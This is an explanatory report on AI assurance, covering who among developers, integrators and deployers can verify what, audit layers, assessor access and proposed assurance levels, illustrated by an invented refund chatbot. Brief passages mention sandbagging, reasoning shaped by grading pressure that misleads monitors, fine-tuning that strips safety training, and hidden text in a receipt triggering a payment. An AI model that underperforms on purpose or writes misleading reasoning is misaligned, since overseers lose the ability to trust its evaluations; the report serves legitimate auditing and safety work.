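# Who can verify what about an AI system: assurance by developers, integrators, deployers and outside assessors

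## Who makes an AI product, and who can check it?

AI assurance means gathering evidence about an AI system, or about an organisation that makes or runs one, and reporting it so that others can judge whether a claim is true. The claim may be that a chatbot gives correct answers, or that a hiring tool treats men and women alike. Buyers, regulators and insurers depend on this evidence because they can rarely check such claims themselves.

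Several companies usually contribute to an AI product, which makes it harder to check. One organisation trains a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that others can build on. Another builds a product around the model, and a third puts the product to use. Each can check things that the others cannot.

### One product, three companies

In an invented example, an online clothes retailer buys a customer-service agent from a software firm to handle complaints about orders. Customers type into a chat window, and the agent looks up their order, checks the returns policy and can refund up to $150 on its own. A member of the retailer's staff must approve any larger refund. The software firm rents the agent's language model from an AI company instead of training its own, and pays by the amount of text it sends.

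Real products already work this way. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) describes an agent that greets a caller by name, checks the status of an order and processes a refund. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported three additions to the same line of customer-service software.

The AI company in the example is the developer. It chose the training data, ran the training and shaped what the model will refuse to do. It tested the model before release and knows which tests went badly. It probably does not know that one of its many customers has connected the model to a payment system, and it has never read the retailer's returns policy.

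The software firm is the integrator. It wrote the standing instructions sent to the model with every message, connected the order database and the refund function, and set the $150 limit. It also added guardrails, which are filters or rules that block or change inputs, outputs or actions. The integrator can test the whole system, but it cannot inspect the model's training data. Once the retailer switches the agent on, the integrator may see few of the live conversations unless it has a contractual right to the logs.

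The retailer is the deployer. It supplies the policy and the order records, and it decides which customers the agent serves and which employees approve large refunds. It also receives the complaints and bears the losses. It knows only what the other two companies choose to tell it about the model's training.

For example, a customer writes that a coat arrived torn. The integrator's software combines that message with the standing instructions, the order record and the relevant passage of the policy, and sends it all to the model. The model returns text, which may be a question for the customer or a request, in a fixed format, to run the refund function for $90. If it requests a refund, ordinary code, not the model, compares the amount with the limit and makes the payment.

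A model is the trained network alone, which turns inputs into outputs. A system is the product built around it, with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and interface. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software trade association BSA, compares the model to an engine and the system to the car. Testing a model shows what text it produces from a given text input. If the system issues refunds, whether the right customer gets the right refund also depends on the database, the payment code and the employee who approves large refunds.

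### Companies that change roles

One company can fill all three roles. Amazon's contact-centre product, Amazon Connect, runs on Amazon's own Nova Sonic speech model and on speech tools from Deepgram and ElevenLabs, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Adds Agentic AI to ‘Connect’ Customer Service Tool*. Amazon also uses the product for its own customer service, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon Connect gets its due at AWS re:Invent 2025*. Amazon is therefore developer, integrator and deployer for Nova Sonic, but only integrator and deployer for the outside speech tools.

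Such overlap is normal among big companies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sorts the world's 100 largest listed companies into 187 roles: 13 create general-purpose models, 53 create specialised AI systems, 25 supply computing or data, and 96 deploy AI in products or services. The sample leaves out several leading developers because their shares were not publicly traded.

A company can also change role by changing the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, and sources disagree about which role a firm has once it does this. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, treats a deployer that fine-tunes a model as a downstream developer. BSA calls a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model an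 integrator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, counts a firm as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, whether by further training or by adding features such as tools. The integrator of the refund agent is a borderline case under that test because it gave its model a payment function.

The practical effect matters more than the label. If the integrator fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old support chats, the developer's published test results describe a somewhat different network from the one in use, and only the integrator can say how different.

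If a retailer puts its own name on another company's AI agent, the software stays the same and the retailer learns nothing new about it, but the law may treat the retailer differently. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, a company that puts its name on another company's high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, takes on the duties of that system's maker.

### What there is to check

A property is a quality or safety characteristic that people can claim and check. Eight properties matter for the refund agent, and the evidence for them is in different places.

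| Property | Meaning | A failure in the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Abilities that could enable mass harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or a weapon | Someone posing as a customer gets weapons advice through the chat window |
| Factual accuracy | What the system states is true | The agent promises a 60-day return period that does not exist |
| Robustness | The system works reliably when conditions vary | A complaint about two orders at once confuses it |
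| Security | The system withstands people who try to exploit it | Hidden text in a photographed receipt triggers a payment |
| Privacy | The system does not leak or infer personal data | The agent gives one customer another's address |
| Fairness | The system treats groups equally and works equally well for them | People who write in imperfect English get fewer refunds for the same fault |
| Fitness for purpose | The system does the job it is there for, in its actual setting | Its answers are correct, but most customers phone anyway |
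| Effective human oversight | People can notice and stop errors, and in practice do | Staff approve every large refund without reading the case |

When chatbots lack an answer, they sometimes invent one that sounds like company policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for these errors.

Which property of a model matters most depends on its use. Saeri and colleagues imagine a hospital and a retailer with the same image-recognition model, whose training neither of them controlled. The hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, and its patients suffer if the model is less accurate on darker skin. The retailer uses it to process returned stock and worries about fraudsters who have learned to fool the image check.

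### Tests, audits and certificates

Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that people often use the terms auditing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and so expect the wrong thing from each.

An evaluation tests or measures how a model or system behaves. For example, the integrator might run 1,000 old complaints through the refund agent and count how often it pays the wrong amount. Somebody still has to decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

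An audit is a systematic, independent examination of evidence against stated criteria or risks, ending in a report or opinion. An auditor of the refund agent might start with the integrator's error rate, then ask who picked the 1,000 complaints, review the payment logs and interview the staff who approve large refunds.

Certification is a statement by an outside body that an organisation, product or process meets a published standard. When a maker publishes a similar statement about its own product, the standards profession calls it a supplier's declaration of conformity (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018). Their primer for NIST, the US standards agency, *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, uses a coffee pot to show how a standard can fall short. A standard that covers the cord but ignores the heating element does not give confidence that the pot is electrically safe. A certificate that covered only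 the refund agent's model would have much the same defect.

### First, second and third parties

The standards profession also sorts checks by who carries them out. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* defines the first party as, generally, the supplier, the second party as the purchaser or user, and the third party as an independent body with no interest in the deal between them. For the refund agent:

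- First-party assurance: the integrator runs its own test conversations before each update.
- Second-party assurance: before signing the contract, the retailer feeds last year's most awkward complaints to a trial version.
- Third-party assurance: an independent security firm tries to trick the agent into paying out, and reports what it managed.

A company's place in this scheme depends on what is being tested. The integrator is a second party when it tests the model it rents, because it is a customer, but it is the first party when it tests the agent it sells. Usage also varies, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applies "second-party" to contractors who evaluate a developer's models, which is nearly the opposite of a customer's check.

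NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) says that companies evaluating their own AI systems benefit from their access to the relevant material, and that internal evaluations were then more mature than independent ones. But it adds that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that independent assessors often lack enough access to judge the risk. Access here means what an assessor may see and do, from sending queries to inspecting the model's internals.

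Outside checks can still find problems that insiders missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and identified safety issues that the developers then addressed. In January 2026 it counted only a small number of specialised private evaluators of the most advanced models, including METR and Apollo Research, and a few government agencies. The wider assurance market includes an estimated 161 firms based in the UK, according to the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from the UK government's science and technology department (DSIT).

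### Who knows the model, and who knows the use

Most of the difficulty in assuring AI products arises because the same party seldom knows both the model and how it is used.

After asking for public comments on AI accountability, NTIA found good reasons to hold both developers and deployers accountable. Developers make the critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge of the resulting system. Deployers share responsibility because a system's real effects depend on where and how someone uses it, and because nobody can identify every risk before then. Commenters disagreed about where to focus. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to concentrate on the companies that operate AI systems. ARC, a research group concerned with dangerous capabilities, argued in effect that the intended use is too narrow a basis for testing. NTIA's answer was to spread accountability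 along the chain, with developers telling deployers the intended uses and deployers reporting back refinements and actual effects.

BSA divides the knowledge more finely. Developers know how they made the model but generally lack information about how other companies use it. Deployers know the particular use, the complaints and the human oversight, but typically lack direct insight into the training. Integrators know what they changed but usually have no direct view of the original training or the later use, even though the integrator is best able to test the assembled refund agent.

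BSA represents companies that sell software, and the recommendation it draws from its description suits them. It argues that responsibilities should fit the role, so that no company faces "unworkable obligations for things outside of their control". The description seems sound, because people without that interest give much the same one. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to design a recruitment system around another company's model. They concluded that the builder of such a system has difficulty getting the technical information it needs to show compliance with EU law, and that the employer using the system may then struggle to oversee it. They analysed one design with one bank, so their work shows how the gap arises but gives little evidence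 of how often it does.

Some of this ignorance is a choice, which BSA's account tends to obscure. A developer that runs the model on its own servers handles every message the refund agent sends. If it does not look at them, the reason is probably a contract or a privacy promise, which the parties could change. Much the same is true of what others do not know about the developer's work. Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, much of this remains undisclosed, some of it because it is proprietary.

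But disclosure would not close the whole gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that some risks arise only when a model is combined with particular software and tools in a particular setting, so its developer cannot fully anticipate them. Suppose customers discover that the refund agent pays twice if they open two chat windows at once. Even a fully open developer could not have warned anyone, because the flaw arose when the integrator connected the model to the payment function.

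It seems sensible to give each task to whoever is best placed to do it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) says that each party should handle the risks for which it has substantially more information or capability than the others. Developers should pass on what downstream companies need, and those companies should ask for more when they need it. This works only if the information exists and someone can find it. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) says that when a company acquires a model, the information it needs to determine the risks is at best scattered across several places and at worst unavailable.

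The same dependence affects outside assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited. An auditor hired by the retailer could trace every refund the agent paid but would still have to rely on the developer's account of how the model was trained.

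## Which layers can be assessed separately, and what access does each need?

The access an assessor needs depends largely on which layer they examine: the company, the model, the system built around the model, or the system in use by real people. An assessor can test a model without meeting the people who made it, but cannot learn how a company makes decisions by questioning its chatbot.

### Governance, model and application audits

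By 2023 auditors had learned to check AI systems built for one purpose, such as screening job applicants, against the rules for that purpose. Because a large language model has no single purpose, *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed three kinds of audit.

A governance audit examines the company that trains the model. The auditors check whether its management would notice risks specific to language models, assemble a dated record of how the company developed the model, and establish who is responsible for what. For the refund agent, this audit would take place at the AI company, perhaps before the software firm became a customer.

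A model audit examines the trained network before anyone adapts it to a particular use. The developer learns from it what to fix, and companies like the software firm learn what the model is bad at.

An application audit examines a product built on the model in two parts. The functionality audit checks whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical and fits the uses the developer intended for the model. If the developer's terms ruled out automated payments, the refund agent would fail this audit however well it worked. The impact audit measures only how the outputs affect different users, social groups and the environment, regardless of the product's purpose or design. It begins before launch, in a simulated setting or with plausible scenarios, and continues afterwards because live use differs from tests in unforeseen ways.

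The audits are meant to inform each other. Application auditors check whether the integrator accounted for the weaknesses found in the model audit. The logs they collect from live products help the developer improve the model, and governance auditors check that the developer has a procedure for using those logs.

It is hard to judge a model that has no particular use yet. Auditors can inspect features that do not depend on a use, such as gaps in the training data, though this is expensive with large datasets. They can also try the model on many possible uses and combine the results. Either way they must decide which properties are worth checking on a model alone, and Mökander and colleagues propose three tests. The property should be:

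- socially relevant, with a direct link to a known social or ethical risk of language models
- predictably transferable, so that it affects the products people later build on the model
- measurable with existing tools and methods

They give four examples and say that others may qualify. Performance is how well the model does on a range of tasks. Robustness is how well it copes with unexpected or hostile prompts. Information security is how hard it is to extract training data, such as a social security number, from the model. Truthfulness is how well the model's statements match the real world. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 38 fields, is one measure of truthfulness.

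Even these properties transfer only partly. Mökander and colleagues concede that a strong TruthfulQA score does not guarantee truthful answers in a specialised field. No general score could show whether the refund agent will describe the retailer's returns policy correctly.

Discrimination is clearly relevant, but they assign it to the application layer because they doubt that anyone can measure it meaningfully on a model alone. What counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and differs between legal systems. Suppose a model replies differently to people who write imperfect English. A language-learning app may be designed to do this, but if the refund agent gives those people less money back, that is unfair and perhaps illegal. A model audit can still uncover a root cause, such as training data that reflects past injustice.

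The proposal requires auditors at every layer to be independent third parties who cooperate with the developer, but it does not specify which organisations should do the auditing. Auditors could come from private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profits or international organisations. Private firms are under pressure to innovate, which suits a fast-moving field, but they depend on good relations with the companies they audit. A government agency might be more independent but slower. The same auditor does not have to cover every layer, since someone who can judge a company's management may know little about machine learning.

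### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers by how much context each considers. Capability evaluation covers the technology: the training data, the model, its filters and its outputs. Human interaction evaluation covers what happens when people use the system. Systemic impact evaluation covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

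Suppose the refund agent invents a 60-day return period. A capability evaluation would measure how often it makes such errors. An evaluation of human interaction would test whether customers believe the agent and return their coats too late. If many shops used similar agents, an evaluation of systemic impact might examine whether people still trusted what any shop told them.

Unlike Mökander and colleagues, Weidinger and colleagues say who should evaluate each layer. They assign it to whoever is best placed to do so, and expect some overlap.

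| Layer | Best placed | Reason | Who else has a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Model developers | They know and control what they are building | Application developers, for filters and fine-tuning they add; independent auditors |
| Human interaction | Application developers | They adapt the model to a use and may hold data on how people use it | Outside specialists, especially where the stakes are high |
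| Systemic impact | Governments, civic groups and other third parties | They have specialist knowledge and public data, and governments must protect the public over long periods | Application developers, through their usage data |

The table has no separate row for a company like the retailer. "Application developer" fits the software firm that built the refund agent, but the retailer receives the complaints and knows which customers gave up on the agent and phoned. When two companies share the work, assessing the human interaction layer requires both of them.

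Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. At that time, at least, most evaluations measured capability, the layer that provides the least evidence about actual harm, and few dealt with human interaction or wider effects.

### Where the schemes disagree

Mökander and colleagues treat a company, its model and the products built on that model as separate layers. Weidinger and colleagues have no layer for the company because they are describing evaluations, and they treat the review of a company's management as part of a broader audit. This difference in scope also explains much of their apparent disagreement about who should act. A developer can be mainly responsible for testing its own model while an independent auditor checks how well it did so.

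They disagree more sharply about stereotypes. Weidinger and colleagues count a model's tendency to reproduce harmful stereotypes as a capability, which an evaluator can measure before the model has any particular use. Mökander and colleagues list benchmarks for stereotyping among the tools of application audits. But Weidinger and colleagues treat a capability result as an early sign of harm, not proof of it, which narrows the disagreement. Under either scheme, someone could measure on the model alone how strongly it links "nurse" with women, but could not treat that number as a finding that a hospital's hiring tool discriminates.

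The schemes also differ on how far assessment should reach. Weidinger and colleagues include effects on the labour market in their systemic layer. Mökander and colleagues think social and political reform can deal with job losses better than audits of particular technologies.

*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes evaluation of components from evaluation of the whole system, and it counts guardrails as a separate component. An assessor would check whether a guardrail works across different models and settings, whether a deployer can adjust it, and whether it meets the relevant standards. Assessing guardrails separately suits the refund agent because its guardrails came from the software firm, not the developer.

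None of these schemes covers in much depth how the company deploying a system is managed. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits of downstream companies but left them out, because the firms building on language models are too numerous and scattered to audit easily. Resaro's *What Can You Actually Assure in AI?* starts with these companies. Its first layer is whether the deploying organisation has the policies, processes and people to run AI responsibly, before any particular system is considered. The second covers the AI product, and the third covers its effects on real people. Resaro is a testing company, so it benefits from a long list of things to assure, but the first layer is a real omission from the other schemes. The retailer's hiring and training determine whether anyone reads a large refund request before approving it, and an audit of the AI company would not examine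 them.

### What queries can show

Software testers call access "black-box" when they see only inputs and outputs, and "white-box" when they can see inside. Writers on AI use these terms in different ways. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "white-box" for full access to the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" for information about how the company built and deployed it. Mökander and colleagues apply "white-box" to an auditor who can also enter the company's offices and question its staff. Two audits reported as white-box may therefore be very different, so it is safer to ask what the assessor could access.

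At minimum, an assessor can send queries and read the replies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes this as the typical position of a regulator or an incident-response team that arrives after something has gone wrong. With this access, an assessor can run a set of test questions or try to trick the system by hand.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this kind of access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the system's design, and exposes fewer of the company's secrets. The results also reflect how the system behaves in practice, but only if the assessor and the customers use the same version with the same settings.

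Mökander and colleagues think application audits usually need little more than queries and public documents. That seems too little for an impact audit that continues after launch. The refund agent may tell a customer that $90 is on its way when the payment code has failed, and only the payment records would show the failure. The assessor also needs logs, the standing instructions and a record of which functions the agent called. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a company that deploys another firm's model typically has this material even though it lacks the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. In the invented example, the software firm and the retailer together have this material, so they could support a fairly thorough application audit without the developer's help.

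Queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to test. If a security firm sends the refund agent 5,000 fraudulent claims and none succeeds, it has learned only about those claims and others like them. Casper and colleagues point out that queries do not let an assessor study the components separately, so the firm also cannot tell whether the model refused the claims or a filter blocked them. If the software firm later loosens the filter, the result may no longer hold. The model's own account is not reliable evidence either, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

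A cooperative developer can make queries more informative by letting the assessor switch off the filters, read the model's written reasoning, or query a version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes these arrangements as black-box access. They help the assessor separate what the model can do from what the safeguards prevent. But sampling still covers only a tiny part of what people might type.

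### What the model's internals add

An assessor with deeper access can see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, and can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a particular reply is, even if it is rare. Without them, an assessor who samples 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of missing a harmful reply that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts.

Access to gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output, lets an assessor search for damaging inputs automatically. Casper and colleagues note that these searches find text that looks like nonsense, so human testers would probably never try it.

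Assessors who are allowed to fine-tune a model can uncover abilities that safety training has hidden. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. If customers are also allowed to fine-tune the model, such tests show what those customers could do.

Internal access can sometimes provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but one with internal access can also train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the user has said they are conservative or liberal. If no classifier can predict this, the model probably does not carry the information it would need to pander.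 Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect, and a poor classifier may fail even when the model does carry the information.

Mökander and colleagues want model auditors to be able to alter the model's parameters, see its training data and review how the developer trained it, but not to investigate the company's management. Some tests need both the model and the data. For example, to check whether a model has memorised rare passages, the auditor has to know what was in the training text.

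An assessor who has only the weights cannot determine which internal tests went badly, which filters the developer will add, or what an integrator will connect to the model. The assessor also cannot tell whether the people who rated the model's answers during training were an unrepresentative group, which would suggest where to look for bias.

Developers worry, with some reason, that deep access will leak their secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and design. But an assessor can examine the internals without taking a copy of the model. The developer can run the assessor's code on its own servers and return only the results, or invite the assessor to a secure room on its premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites in person. They also admit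 that nobody has yet designed remote access that is thorough, flexible and secure at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system that protects both sides' secrets, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

### What records, staff and time add

A governance audit requires access to the company as well as its technology. Mökander and colleagues ask for privileged access to facilities, documents and staff, which auditors of corporate IT already have. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a longer list, including board minutes, incident reports, records of computing use, messages in which staff approved a release, and casual conversations with employees. An auditor can use these to check whether the company followed its own safety policy when it released a model, and whether its published test results match the internal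 ones.

Documents cannot replace tests, however. In the comparison by Casper and colleagues, outside-the-box information lets an auditor assess the training data and methods, but does not by itself allow any tests of the model. Full access to the model does not give an auditor access to the company's files either, so an auditor may have a great deal of one and almost none of the other. Even when a company shares many files, it has usually chosen which ones to share, and they cannot show what the retailer does with the refund agent.

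Charnock and colleagues add time as a separate requirement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. External evaluators of two Anthropic models in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed, so they find mainly the obvious problems. Over a longer period, however, the developer may change the model so much that the evaluators end up testing something different from what it releases.

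The same code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it exactly. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels: queries with minimal information, partial access to internals with substantial information, and full access to internals and information. They think the lowest level might suit a minor update to an existing model, and the highest a release decision that depends on the evaluators' result.

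### AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report also need to know how much confidence the auditor's access and effort justify. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and can say more about the company as a whole.

| Level | Typical time and access | Example of what the auditor may conclude | What could still be wrong |
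|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and a little internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Some abilities appear only under skilled testing; actual practice differs from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | The problem lies in something the auditor did not sample; the company has hidden a training run |
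| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The company has had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company has tampered with the monitoring, or several parties have colluded |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Somebody has used a completely new method of evasion |

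At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says. At AAL-2 the conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditor gathered directly, though the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. Only AAL-4 is meant to satisfy a reader who expects the company to cheat whenever it can. The idea comes from arms control, and the proposal suggests governments might one day need such audits to check an agreement between the United States and China.

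In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described only AAL-1 as achievable immediately. It listed the evaluation group METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of that level. It said AAL-2 should be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027. It estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels, but called these estimates very uncertain. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

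The levels concern developers, so the software firm and the retailer could not obtain one for the refund agent. They could still read the developer's audit report, but an AAL-1 conclusion applies to the system the auditor tested, which may not be the version the software firm rents.

### Can the layers really be separated?

*Frontier AI Auditing* cautions against assessing any part in isolation. It uses the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company by one component. An auditor may examine a company's safest product and miss a riskier one that only staff use. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Its public service may be well defended while its model weights are easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. The paper proposes keeping the separate checks but having a lead auditor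 interpret each result in light of the whole company.

People sometimes cannot tell the layers apart, although that answer assumes they can. Weidinger and colleagues describe the boundaries between their layers as gradual. For example, when a tester tries to make a chatbot write a scam, the same test shows what the chatbot can do, which belongs to the capability layer, and how much effort the tester needed, which belongs to the human interaction layer.

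Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that training data poses the same problem for their distinction between governance and model audits. How a developer collects and cleans its data is part of how it runs its business, so governance auditors have good reason to review it. But a model picks up biases from its data, so model auditors often need to review it too. Mökander and colleagues accept that the boundaries overlap and could be drawn differently, but argue that the distinction still helps auditors identify different kinds of risk.

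The reply is persuasive for training data, because the two audits check the same material for different problems. A governance auditor might check whether the company had a sound procedure for removing personal records, while a model auditor might check whether the text contains so little Bengali that the model will serve Bengali speakers badly. A company could do well on one audit and badly on the other.

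The overlap still creates a risk that each auditor will assume the other has checked the data. Mökander and colleagues say that the three audits give effective assurance only when somebody coordinates them, but they do not say who should do so. They developed the scheme from a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, not from trial audits, so their paper offers no evidence of how often separate auditors would leave the data unchecked.

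## What can be established about a model before anyone builds on it?

The AI company finished the underlying model long before the software firm wrote instructions for its refund agent. At that point, anyone who paid for queries could have measured how often the model answered correctly. Outsiders would have needed the company to give them access to find out where the training data came from.

| What to find out | Who can check it | What the check takes |
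|---|---|---|
| How often the model answers correctly, refuses or guesses | Anyone who can pay for queries | Questions with known answers, preferably unpublished |
| Which dangerous tasks it can help with | Evaluators with deeper access | A version without filters, specialist testers and time |
| Which training texts it has memorised | Anyone can find examples; estimating the total takes deeper access | The training text, or a large sample of it |
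| Where the data came from and how the training worked | The developer, or an auditor it admits | Records and staff |
| Whether a thief could steal the weights | The developer, or an auditor it admits | Tests of the company's own computers and procedures |
| What the developer's staff do with the model | The developer, or an auditor it admits | Logs of internal use |

### What a paying customer can measure

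Accuracy is the easiest property to check. A tester gives the model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and counts the correct replies. But if the questions are on the public internet, the model may have been trained on them, in which case the score partly measures memory. The developer can search its training data for the questions, but outsiders usually can't, so they are better off writing new questions and keeping them private.

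To measure refusals, a tester needs one list of requests that the model ought to refuse and another of harmless requests that look similar, such as a customer asking how to kill the moths in a wool coat. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first list but be useless, so neither score is very informative alone.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test lets a model admit that it does not know. The "hallucination rate" is the percentage of guesses among the questions that the model fails to answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon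 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, so customers who use other settings may see different rates.

These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out the questions that a model gets right. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the other 100 gives 59 wrong answers. A model that answers only 500 correctly but guesses wrong on 11% of the rest gives 55. A user would see almost the same number of false statements from each, even though the two rates are far apart.

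Which number matters depends on the questions people will ask. The refund agent's customers will ask about one retailer's returns policy, which the model probably never saw in training. If the agent's software fails to supply the right passage, a model that declines to answer is much safer than one that has broader general knowledge but guesses. The software firm can compare several models on this before choosing one, without help from their developers.

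### What takes the developer's permission

Anyone can test a model for memorised training data by giving it the opening of a text, such as a newspaper article, and checking whether it continues word for word. If several distinctive sentences match, the model was almost certainly trained on a copy of the article. A failure to match shows little, because a different opening might have worked. An evaluator who has the training text can also test randomly chosen passages to estimate what share of them the model reproduces.

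Queries reveal much less about how the developer trained the model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on a safety report that Anthropic published in August 2026, lists several lapses that the company itself disclosed. Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had left some agents that had access to sensitive resources unmonitored and unrestricted.

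The first of these lapses can make other evidence less reliable. Many safety checks involve reading what a model writes while it works through a problem. If training rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader, the model may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does. Even after reading a thousand of these passages, an outside tester would not know that the training had made them less informative.

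Even the developer can be slow to notice a problem. According to a commentary on the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse.

An auditor can examine how a company uses its own models internally if the company agrees. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that these companies use themselves. The evaluators had access to the companies' best internal models, those models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used them. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside assessments instead rely on public information and public products, which rarely show whether a company softened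 or withheld an unfavourable result.

### What a passed or failed test shows

If a model completes a task in a fair test, it is capable of that task. The tester only has to make sure that the answer was not in the training data and that the model did not exploit a fault in the test or succeed by luck.

A model's failure on a test has many more possible explanations than a success. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, lacked a tool that a real attacker would give it, or received poor instructions from a tester who stopped after two days. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An evaluator who wants to show that a model cannot do something therefore has to show that the testing would have brought out the ability if the model had it.

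Repeated failures can also mislead. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. It will fail 20 tests in a row about 36% of the time, and the evaluator may report that it never succeeded. A criminal who tries 100 times has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

When a model fails a test, evaluators can strengthen the evidence that it lacks the ability by ruling out other explanations. They can disable filters and refusals, supply better tools, and check that their methods bring out the ability in a model known to have it. The conclusion still depends on the methods available at the time. Someone could find a better way to prompt the same model a year later, and the published result would then be wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

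This form of argument also depends on tests that models fail. Once a model passes every test, its developer has to find other evidence for reassurance. Anthropic has argued that its models are still some way from automating its research, but the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that they had scored near the top of the company's best task-based tests. Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

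### From a test score to harm

A capability score does not measure harm, because a person still has to get useful help from the model and act on it. Leading models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether such models help beginners in an actual laboratory.

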